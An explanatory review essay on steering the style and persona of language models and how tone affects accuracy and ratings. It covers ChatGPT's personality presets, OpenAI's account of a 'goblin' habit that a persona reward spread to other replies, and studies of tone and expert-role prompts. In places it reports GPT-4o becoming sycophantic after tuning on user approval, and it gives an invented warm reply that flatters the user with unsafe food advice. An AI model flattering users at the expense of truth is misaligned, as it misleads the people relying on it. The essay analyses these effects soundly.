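# Steering the style and persona of language models, and what it does to helpfulness

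## What it means to steer a model's style, and how helpfulness is measured

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained further to hold conversations. The style of a reply is how it is written, including its tone, warmth, length and formatting, as distinct from what it says. A persona is a set of traits that a model displays together, such as those of a sarcastic tutor. Steering a model means deliberately changing its style or persona.

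Suppose someone asks whether chicken that thawed in the refrigerator can go back into the freezer. A warm assistant might reply, "How sensible of you not to waste it! Yes, if it stayed in the fridge the whole time you can safely refreeze it. It may turn out a little drier, but please don't worry." A neutral assistant, meaning one that is plain, concise and unemotional (some studies say "flat" or "cold"), might reply, "Yes, if it stayed in the refrigerator. Expect some loss of moisture." A playful one might reply, "Back to the ice age with it! If the bird never left the fridge, refreezing is safe. It'll come out drier, so have gravy standing by." All three replies give the same answer, condition and warning, and good steering should not change these.

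Style and content seldom separate cleanly in real replies. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) retrained small open models to take on eleven personas and showed how several versions of one model answered when asked where to buy steroids. All of them declined, and the researchers describe the change as one of "manner over content". But the original model replied only that it couldn't help, while the sarcastic version mentioned legal supplements, and the protective version distinguished medical uses and offered more information about legal alternatives. Someone who wanted to know what to do next would therefore learn more from some of these refusals than from others.

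### Where the default assistant comes from

A language model has a style even before anyone steers it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, offers an account of how that style arises. During pre-training the model learns to continue documents such as novels, forum threads, speeches and code. To continue a quarrel in a novel well, it has to represent what each character wants and how each one talks, so it learns to write in many voices. A pre-trained model can already serve as a rough assistant. In 2021 Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made another helpful reply the most likely continuation. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the assistant's replies closer to what the developers prefer.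 On this account, post-training refines one of the many characters the model can already produce. Marks and colleagues point out that Claude, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors", which is natural for a human character but hard to explain as a goal of training. They are unsure how complete the account is.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three open models. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant and leviathan, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then identified the directions along which the roles' activations differed most. The main direction ran from fantastical figures at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default assistant lay almost at the consultant extreme. For the one model whose pre-trained version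 was also available, they found nearly the same directions before post-training, which fits the idea that the assistant draws on material learned in pre-training.

However, the defaults differed between models. Gemma's was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, and Llama's to traits such as patient, diplomatic and supportive. An experiment that compares a "warm" model with an unsteered one therefore compares two styles, and the gap between them depends on the model. Lu and colleagues also conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default. Emotional conversations can pull it away unintentionally, and developers can move it deliberately in several ways.

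### Four ways to impose a style

The simplest way to steer a model's style is to describe the style you want in a prompt. A system prompt contains instructions that the developer or operator puts before a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Users can write similar instructions in a settings page. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied prompting in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, partly because most users have neither the computing power to retrain a model nor access to its internals. They define steerability as how far a model's behaviour can move from its unprompted baseline, and they varied the steering effort by changing the number of statements of principle in the system prompt. Many models shifted only to a limited extent, and often more readily in one direction than in the opposite one.

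Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. For each persona, Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements of character. A second model, with those statements in its prompt, wrote replies in character, and training pushed the first model towards these and away from its own ordinary replies. The researchers then trained it on 12,000 transcripts in which it had described itself or conversed with itself. When told to stop playing a persona, models that had been given one in a system prompt often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, while fine-tuned models were the most likely to keep theirs. An automatic judge also found the fine-tuned replies more coherent than prompted ones, in 89% of comparisons for Llama but only 57% for Gemma. The judge was the same model that had written the training replies, so the coherence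 result is somewhat suspect.

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that strengthens or weakens a trait when added to the model's activations as it writes. The operator adjusts the vector by multiplying it by a single number, the steering strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards fifty behaviours and found that the trait grew more visible up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance kept falling as the strength increased. Averaged over all trials, steered replies scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, against about 80 for prompted ones.

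A fairer comparison looks at each strength separately. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods this way, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. No vector method expressed its target more strongly than the better of the two prompting methods without also causing more side effects. Vector methods are also weaker when the target is precise. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests targets at three levels, such as general enthusiasm, a celebratory manner, and use of the word "hooray". Responses were scored out of 4 for how well they expressed the target, how fluent they were, and how well they followed the user's request. On Gemma, prompting scored near 3 at every level, while a simple vector's score fell from 2.76 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the narrowest. The models steered by vectors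 in all these comparisons had at most nine billion parameters, so the ranking may not carry over to the largest assistants.

Routing sends a message to another model and leaves the original model unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user explicitly asks for. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that some sensitive conversations would go to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. The head of ChatGPT said that such switches are temporary and happen message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Because the second model differs in knowledge and reasoning as well as tone, we can learn little about the effect of style from a difference in helpfulness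 after a switch.

| Method | Who can use it | How to undo it | Can its strength vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers and operators; users through custom instructions | Delete the text | Roughly, through wording and number of instructions |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights or a provider's training service | Go back to the earlier weights | Mostly fixed during training |
| Steering vector | Anyone who can run the model and alter its activations | Stop adding the vector | Yes, by a number, with growing side effects |
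| Routing | The provider | Send the next message to the first model | No, only a choice among models |

*Persona Cartography*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that prompts and activation methods take few resources but are brittle, while fine-tuning may be more robust but is resource-intensive and inflexible. Vectors were not uniformly brittle in tests by Maiya and colleagues, though. When told to break character, steered personas held up fairly well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen.

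### Four measures that share a name

Researchers and companies use "helpfulness" for at least four quantities. Accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. Rated helpfulness is the score that users give a reply or a conversation. Win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which people (or another model standing in for them) prefer the model's reply to an alternative. The fourth is satisfaction and attachment over weeks, meaning whether people stay content with an assistant, keep returning to it and mind losing it, which no test of single replies can measure.

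An invented case shows how far these measures can diverge. This time the chicken sat on the kitchen counter overnight. The plain reply correctly says to throw it away. The warm reply says that everyone does this now and then, and that if the meat smells fine it can go back in the freezer. A hundred people score both replies out of ten. Sixty of them don't know that chicken left out overnight is unsafe, and they give the warm reply 8 and the plain one 7. The other forty do know, and they give the warm reply 3 and the plain one 7. The plain reply is more accurate and has the higher average rating, 7 to 6, but the warm reply wins 60% of the paired comparisons. A developer who watched only the win rate would choose the dangerous reply, and couldn't tell from any of the three numbers which assistant these people would still be using a month later.

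People's ratings of AI replies respond to features they don't list among their priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first said how much seven qualities of an AI reply mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. Participants said helpfulness and factual accuracy mattered most. Yet among replies to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language tracked the ratings at least as closely as the paper's text-based measures of the seven qualities did. Those measures are crude, since counting words can't detect a falsehood, and participants who valued a quality highly did favour models that other people perceived as strong in it. The ratings therefore reflect quality, but also a good deal about presentation.

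Win rates have the same mixture. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that, for a user with average tastes, a reply with a table beats an otherwise identical reply without one 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the version without. Win rates also depend heavily on what the judges are asked. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a hundred annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%, though seeing both questions on one screen may have influenced them.

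A correct reply does little good if the reader comes away with the wrong belief, so the accuracy of replies and the accuracy of readers' beliefs are separate measures. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged claims using AI advice phrased in several rhetorical patterns. The pattern that most improved their judgments ranked in the middle for preference, and the pattern they liked most produced no gain in accuracy that remained significant after statistical correction. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Participants could check the answers elsewhere, and they agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Because the two chatbots were equally accurate by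 design, measuring only the replies would have missed this difference.

Companies have run into these gaps in public. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, recounts that in April 2025 an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, tuned on users' thumbs-up clicks, made it extremely sycophantic, so that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of the truth. OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. Four months later it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but the protests were so strong that it restored the model for paying users within about a day.

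### The assumption under test

Attempts to control style are older than ChatGPT. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) varied four properties of a small chit-chat model, including how often it repeated itself and how often it asked questions, and had people judge eight aspects of the resulting conversations. Well-chosen settings made the model more engaging. A year later, *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) trained a larger model to reply in any of 217 styles by attaching the style's name to its input. According to Lambert, Anthropic set the goal of a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant in 2021 and introduced training from a written list of principles in 2022. Activation steering followed in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic made character an explicit stage in the training of Claude 3. That year it also released,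 for one day, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because a single internal feature had been turned up.

Most of this work assumes that style can change without changing substance. Smith and colleagues reported that their model could alter its style without substantial damage to other conversational metrics, but they studied open-ended chat, where few replies are right or wrong. If the assumption holds for assistants that people consult about medicine or money, a change of style may affect ratings, win rates and attachment, but it should not affect accuracy. Maiya and colleagues report that their character training had little or no effect on general capabilities, apart from a persona designed to mislead. However, their results differed between models. After training for a gentle, loving persona, Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions,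 hardly changed (45.9% to 45.4%), while Qwen's fell from 54.7% to 47.4%. The same Qwen model gained ten points on a test of common-sense reasoning.

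## ChatGPT's selectable personalities and the goblin habit

ChatGPT users can change the chatbot's style by choosing from a menu instead of writing a prompt. OpenAI calls the options personalities, or base styles, and introduced the first four with its model GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the Cynic as sarcastic, the Robot as precise and emotionless, the Listener as warm and laid-back, and the Nerd as playful and curious. Anyone who picked none of them got Default. Microsoft had already given its Bing chatbot creative, balanced and precise modes in 2023, and Anthropic had added concise, explanatory and formal styles to Claude in November 2024.

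### The settings in late 2026

OpenAI has since revised the menu twice. On 12 November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1, it added three personalities and renamed the old ones. On 17 March 2026 it withdrew Nerdy and moved its users to Default. The release notes list no further change up to 30 October 2026, which leaves Default and six alternatives.

| Preset | Manner | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | The standard style |
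| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry, but practical | August 2025, as Cynic |
| Efficient | Concise and plain | August 2025, as Robot |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty | August 2025, as Listener |
| Professional | Polished and formal | November 2025 |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging | November 2025 |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative | November 2025 |
| Nerdy | Playful and curious | August 2025, as Nerd; withdrawn March 2026 |

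OpenAI has also changed the Default personality, so someone who never opened the settings would still have seen several styles within six months. On 15 August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was too reserved, OpenAI made its default warmer by adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests. On 22 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, this time through the system prompt.

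Since 19 December 2025, users have also been able to adjust four characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each has a menu with three choices, More, Default and Less, though people often call these controls sliders. TechRadar's reviewer would have preferred real sliders (*ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*). The characteristics work on top of the chosen personality, as do custom instructions and anything ChatGPT has saved in memory about the user. These layers can conflict. For instance, a saved preference for serious replies may weaken or override a playful personality, so two people who both selected Quirky may get different styles.

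### What OpenAI says the settings leave alone

OpenAI says on its help page about personalities that choosing one changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. The personality also shouldn't affect everything the user asks for. If someone who has selected Friendly wants Python code to calculate shipping costs, ChatGPT should write ordinary working code without chatty asides. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the instruction for the Less warmth setting is to use a more emotionally neutral tone while keeping "the same response length and completeness".

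OpenAI illustrates that setting with two short replies to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The warmer one recommends preparing a few strong stories, practising out loud and being curious about the team. The cooler one is about as long, but it recommends researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples and questions, and confirming the logistics. Only the cooler reply would help a candidate who hadn't thought of looking up the company. These are illustrations, perhaps edited by hand, and one pair can't establish a pattern, but they do show how hard it is to change the tone without changing the content, even for a company that is trying to.

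The sample replies for the personalities also differ in substance. Asked whether it is overthinking to worry about a message that someone read an hour ago without answering, the Professional version answers yes, probably, while the Efficient version says that nothing can be concluded without more data. Asked whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient version names the group of ants that does and describes what they do with the plant material they collect. The Quirky version jokes that ants were running mushroom ranches "while dinosaurs were still wandering around". Ants probably took up farming about 66 million years ago, around the time the dinosaurs died out, so the joke's timing is doubtful, and the plainer replies make no such claim.

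OpenAI's descriptions of the presets cover behavior as well as tone. Candid should point out risks and gaps, Friendly may ask a clarifying question, and Efficient will occasionally cite references for factual claims. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* tells developers that a personality written into the instructions helps to control verbosity, structure and "decision-making style". The claim that the settings don't affect ChatGPT's abilities can still be true if "abilities" means what it could do when asked. But most users take the answer they are given, and a model that keeps all its abilities can still leave out a warning or add a false detail because of its personality. Accuracy scores for each personality would show how often that happens, but OpenAI gives none to support its claim.

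### From an odd word to a suspect preset

The most detailed public evidence about any of these presets concerns Nerdy and comes from OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, because the words were still uncommon and a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming.

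Staff and users both noticed another, more obvious jump in mentions of creatures after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. A second analysis found the mentions concentrated among people who had selected the Nerdy personality. That preset used a system prompt describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" with a passion for truth, science and critical thinking. OpenAI instructed the model to puncture pretension with playful language, enjoy the strangeness of the world and avoid taking weighty subjects too seriously. The published parts of the prompt don't mention goblins or any other creature.

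Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". To see how lopsided that is, imagine a million responses that contain 300 mentions between them. The 25,000 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of these, or 8 per thousand responses. The other 975,000 would share the remaining 100, or about 0.1 per thousand. A Nerdy reply was therefore about 78 times as likely to contribute a mention as any other reply. (The total of 300 is invented, but the ratio comes out the same whatever total we choose.)

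OpenAI took the concentration as evidence against the simple explanation that the models had picked up a fashion from the internet, since a fashion should have spread more evenly. But the figure of 78 doesn't isolate the effect of the preset, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may well talk more about fantasy games, where goblins are common. The figure also counts mentions, so one reply that mentions goblins six times counts as much as six replies that mention them once each.

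### The reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI produced the Nerdy style partly with the system prompt and partly by using reinforcement learning to train its models to carry out the personality. In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a task, which researchers call rollouts. A reward signal scores each answer, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

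Mentions seemed to increase with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that did not. Because the tasks were the same, a difference in reward scores could not come from nerdy users asking different questions. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

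That percentage measures how widespread the preference was across datasets, not how much it changed the scores, which OpenAI has not published. We also don't know whether the reward responded to the words themselves. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways as well, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "fault" in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. The outcome would be much the same either way, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, including features that nobody meant to reward.

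### How the habit got out of its preset

So far the explanation covers only people who had selected Nerdy, because OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But a third of the goblin mentions came from replies given without that prompt. Some of those were surely legitimate, in stories or questions about folklore. To find out whether the rest had leaked, meaning that the trained style had spread to replies without the prompt, OpenAI tracked the mention rate with and without it during training. The two rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion.

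The relative increase matters because a large gap between the two conditions does not show that the training affected only one of them. Suppose that there were 2 mentions per thousand replies with the prompt and 0.025 without it at the start of training, and that training multiplied both rates by four, to 8 and 0.1. The preset would have 80 times as many mentions per reply both before and after training, even though the habit had grown just as fast everywhere else. Anyone who checked only whether the style was much stronger with the prompt than without it would have missed the growth outside the preset.

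The first reason a reward given under one prompt can change replies to other prompts is that the model uses the same weights for all of them. Say that someone asks why a program crashes, and the model, under the Nerdy prompt, blames "a little goblin in the loop". The answer scores well, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Some of the adjusted weights also help to produce the answer when someone asks the same question without the prompt. The Nerdy reward was never applied to answers given without the prompt, so it did nothing to keep goblins out of them. OpenAI likewise concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will stay within the condition that produced it.

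The second reason is that companies reuse what their models write. OpenAI describes a loop that begins when the reward favours a playful style and some of the favoured answers happen to mention creatures. The model then mentions creatures in more of its rollouts. Some of these rollouts become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them becomes even more likely to mention creatures. Its rollouts can then become training examples too. When OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

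It isn't clear how much each route contributed. The parallel rise during training suggests that shared weights can spread a habit without reused data. The best evidence for the loop is that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy preset. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the faulty reward may have acted on it directly. It is also unclear whether the stored examples kept the Nerdy prompt that had produced them. If OpenAI had dropped the prompt, the model would have learned to mention goblins in response to ordinary requests, which would largely explain the leak.

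OpenAI also doesn't report training a comparable model without the Nerdy reward, which would show how many goblins would have appeared anyway. The company cautiously writes that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the personality training. Transfer is the most plausible explanation, given the preference in the audit, the parallel rise and the contaminated data. It also fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that, in small open models, fine-tuned personas were harder to remove than prompted ones.

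This suggests that a developer who wants a style to appear under only one condition has to measure the style when the condition doesn't hold, as well as reward it when the condition does. The developer probably also has to train against the style outside that condition, for instance by giving the model the same tasks without the prompt and rewarding plain answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether its training included anything like this.

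It is less certain how far the lesson extends, because OpenAI tracked words. It has not shown that the rest of the Nerdy persona, such as its enthusiasm or its disrespect for solemnity, also spread to replies outside that persona. Those traits would have been harder to detect. "Goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count, and it looks out of place in a reply about spreadsheets. If a reward for a friendly preset made every reply slightly more flattering, there would be no single word to search for.

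### The repairs

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by retiring the Nerdy preset, which it announced twelve days after launching GPT-5.4. It told users that it wanted to simplify the options and improve the quality of responses. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped, as expected, because Nerdy had produced two thirds of them. Retiring the preset did not change the model's weights, so any tendency to mention goblins that had spread to other replies remained.

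OpenAI later changed the training itself, removing the reward that favoured creatures and filtering out training data that contained creature words. Such a filter catches only the words on its list, so it would miss a mannerism without a characteristic word, such as opening with a joke. OpenAI says the investigation also produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour, which may help with less conspicuous habits. It had not yet reported how often a model trained from the start on the filtered data mentioned creatures, so we can't tell from its account how well these measures worked.

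These measures came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed the model's fondness for goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the system prompt. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex's code. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes the rule, which appeared twice in the prompt and told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI was thus using a system prompt to suppress a habit that had begun with a different system prompt and spread through training. It also published a command that starts Codex without the rule, for users who prefer the model's original style.

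OpenAI's figures in this case are all word counts or comparisons of reward scores. It reports no test of whether Nerdy replies were more or less accurate than others, or whether the habit made ordinary replies worse when it spread to them. Some users complained of overfamiliarity and others had chosen Nerdy on purpose, but OpenAI gives no satisfaction ratings from either group. During the training runs, it could have checked accuracy directly by asking the model the same questions with known answers before and after the personality training, each time with and without the Nerdy prompt. Comparing the four scores would have shown whether a preset devoted to truth and critical thinking made ChatGPT any more truthful, and whether the training had changed the accuracy of answers for people who never chose it.

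## Tone instructions and expert roles written into the prompt

OpenAI shaped the Nerdy preset with both a prompt and training, so we can't use the goblins to learn what a prompt does by itself. Most people who steer a model can only use a prompt. They add a sentence such as "Please be friendly" or "You are an expert in tax law" and leave the weights alone. This requires little more than processing a few extra words, and anyone who can open the prompt can read, change or delete the request. Predicting the model's response from the wording is much harder.

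### One adjective at a time

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, tested whether a single style instruction also changes qualities it doesn't mention. To find realistic instructions, they collected the style words in the prompts of 342 conversational agents from 127 papers published between 2023 and 2025. Just over half of the agents had only one such word. They kept the words that appeared in at least five papers and merged near-synonyms, which left twelve, including concise, expert, helpful, friendly and efficient.

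They then took 200 opening messages, half of them requests to chatbots and half everyday conversation, and had three models answer each one. The neutral system prompt gave only the topic, while the styled prompt added a sentence such as "Please be concise in your response." One of the three models, Qwen3-8B, also judged the replies. For each message, it compared the styled reply with the neutral one and chose which was more expert, which was more helpful, and so on for all twelve qualities. A 50% win rate for the styled replies means the instruction did not change that quality, and a lower rate means the instruction reduced it.

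When the prompt asked for concise replies, they won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. Asking for efficiency also lowered both, though by less. Some effects ran in only one direction. For example, the judge found replies more efficient when the prompt asked for an expert (66.0%), even though asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

Length could explain these side effects, because a short answer has less room to display knowledge. In a revised version of the study, Cho and colleagues gave every reply to a message the same target length, used eight models and a stronger judge, and dropped "concise" and other words about length. Side effects remained common. Across all pairs of different qualities, win rates were on average 16.6 percentage points away from 50%, and 59% of the pairs moved by at least ten points. Length therefore can't explain side effects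 in general. It may still explain much of the finding in the paper's title, since the effect of asking for concise replies can't be tested with length held fixed.

The most consistent side effect in the revised study was that friendly replies seemed less professional. In everyday conversation, this effect ranked first on six of the eight models. On Qwen3.5-27B, one of the six, friendly replies won only 9% of the comparisons on professionalism. The ranking favoured effects that contradicted another model's estimate of how similar the two words were in meaning, so people may find this effect less surprising than its rank implies. Side effects were milder when users had a task to complete. In those conversations, asking the same Qwen model to be professional lowered its win rate for friendliness to 37%.

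Cho and colleagues examined one small model, Gemma 4 E4B, to see what "friendly" had added. In 62% of the pairs, the friendly reply had an exclamation mark and the neutral one had none. This was true of 67% of the pairs where the judge found the friendly reply less professional, but only 29% of the others. The friendly replies also contained more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", more follow-up questions and more good wishes. These are correlations, but they suggest that an adjective gives imprecise control because the model adds everything it has learned to associate with that word. The prompt doesn't mention exclamation marks, so an operator who reads only the prompt won't expect them.

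### Asking for the lost quality back

The simplest correction is to ask for both qualities at once. The table shows win rates against neutral replies for the six models whose professionalism fell most notably when they were asked to be friendly. "Both" means the prompt asked the model to be friendly but professional.

| Model | Friendliness, "friendly" only | Friendliness, both | Professionalism, "friendly" only | Professionalism, both |
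|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 83% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 73% | 16% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 84% | 62% | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 64% | 22% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 77% | 15% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95% | 76% | 9% | 60% |

Every figure in the two "both" columns is above 50%, so the judge usually found these replies friendlier and more professional than the neutral ones. An operator who wants a moderate amount of each quality could reasonably call that a success, although Cho and colleagues emphasise that friendliness fell on five of the six models.

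The researchers also tried three corrections that change the model itself. They added a steering vector for the missing quality, fine-tuned the model to imitate replies written under the double instruction, and trained it to prefer those replies to ones that were only friendly. On Qwen3.5-27B, these methods raised professionalism to between 41% and 53%, less than the double instruction did, and reduced friendliness more. On the smaller Qwen model, preference training overshot, raising professionalism from 15% to 89% but lowering friendliness to 43%, below the neutral level.

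How much a correction weakens the requested style depends on whether the two qualities compete. In the original experiment, adding "expert" to a request for concise replies raised Llama 3's win rate for expertise from 28% to 71%, but its win rate for conciseness fell from 81% to 48%, so the replies were no more concise than neutral ones. Adding "efficient" to "polite" on Qwen3 8B, however, raised politeness from 70% to 98%. An operator could also try to avoid the conflict by describing the features directly, such as by asking for a friendly reply without exclamation marks. Xu and colleagues found that prompts work well for such narrow targets, though Cho and colleagues tested only adjectives.

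No human readers compared the replies in either version. A second judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the first on 76% of individual comparisons and almost perfectly on the overall pattern, but two language models may share the same biases. More importantly, a win on expertise means only that the reply sounded more expert to the judge, so the experiment can't show whether the concise replies contained more mistakes.

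### Telling the model that it is an expert

Another common kind of prompt gives the model an expert role, and questions with known answers can test whether this improves accuracy. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave nine open models 2,410 factual questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. They compared 162 roles, such as lawyer, software engineer and mother, with a prompt that contained only the question. No role produced a statistically significant improvement across the models, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than the others.

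Accuracy did rise considerably when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, but chance alone can produce such a gain. If 162 people each guessed independently at a four-option question, at least one would almost certainly be right, and an examiner with the answer key could pick that person. When the researchers tried to predict the best role without seeing the results, their methods often did no better than choosing at random.

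Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested seven models with a different set of 162 personas, including nationalities, ideologies and levels of education. They also ran 30 versions of "a helpful assistant" to measure how much wording alone changed the results. Results varied more across the personas than across these versions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart, and the worst was a "person with fascism ideology". GPT-4's gap was much smaller, averaging 4.58 points over three tests.

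Expert personas helped only in narrow cases. The psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions, two places above using no persona, but 56th on MMLU as a whole, where using no persona ranked first. On health questions, using no persona beat all eleven medical roles. The ranks are based on each persona's average performance across the models, so they don't measure how many more questions a model would get right with a good role.

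Later work has mostly found the same unreliability. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert roles often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models tested. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that expert roles didn't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, while roles such as layperson or toddler often reduced it. This makes sense if a role affects only how the model uses what it knows, since playing a toddler can then lead it to leave out knowledge it has, but playing a physicist can't supply knowledge it lacks. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often still encourages users to assign roles.

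### Knowledge tasks and tasks judged on manner

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) propose that results are mixed because expert roles worsen performance on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge from pre-training but improve it on tasks that depend on manner, such as tone, formatting and following the user's intent. They tested six models with twelve roles, each written in short, medium and long forms.

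On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest role description and 66.3% with the longest. MT-Bench tested the manner of responses using open-ended requests in eight categories, with a judging model scoring the responses out of ten. Expert roles raised the scores for writing, role-play, reasoning, science and extracting information from a text, and lowered those for mathematics, coding and the humanities. In one example, a model asked for a professional email wrote a fuller one when given a writing role, adding a subject line and specific requests for feedback, and its score rose from 7 to 9. In another, a model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when told it was a mathematics expert.

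The researchers suggest that a role puts the model into a mode of following instructions, which interferes with recall. That would fit the finding that longer descriptions do more harm, but they did not test this directly. The two kinds of task also don't divide neatly, since reasoning falls on one side and mathematics on the other. The error margins are wide. On Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score fell from 7.40 ± 0.58 to 6.75 ± 1.0.

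Results differed across the other models. On Mistral-7B, matched expert roles lowered scores in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing (8.05 to 7.45) and role-play (8.60 to 7.05). On Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU accuracy fell from 68.4% to 46.3%. Its social sciences score was only 21.8%, although random guessing among four options should give about 25%. The role may therefore have disrupted how the model gave its answers, perhaps by making it use the wrong format, whether or not it also impaired recall. On two models trained to reason at length, almost any role improved reasoning and coding scores, whether or not it matched the task. The extra text probably mattered more there than the claim to expertise.

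All these models had about seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the loss may differ considerably in the assistants that most people use. Several teams, using different models and questions, have found that expert roles don't reliably improve factual accuracy. The evidence that they improve manner is weaker. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Where Persona Prompting Works And When It Backfires* advised readers to write with a persona and then check the facts without one. That is sensible, but the Mistral results suggest testing the persona on the model in question before relying on it, even for writing.

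### A cold manner over a hundred turns

All the experiments described so far tested single replies. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whether a prompted style lasts through a long conversation. A language model wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, divided equally among entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. The researchers ran every script on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash under default, sarcastic and cold conditions, producing 90,000 replies. The cold system prompt described a consultant who acts "like a machine", gives sound information in formal, procedural language and offers no empathy. A judging model scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

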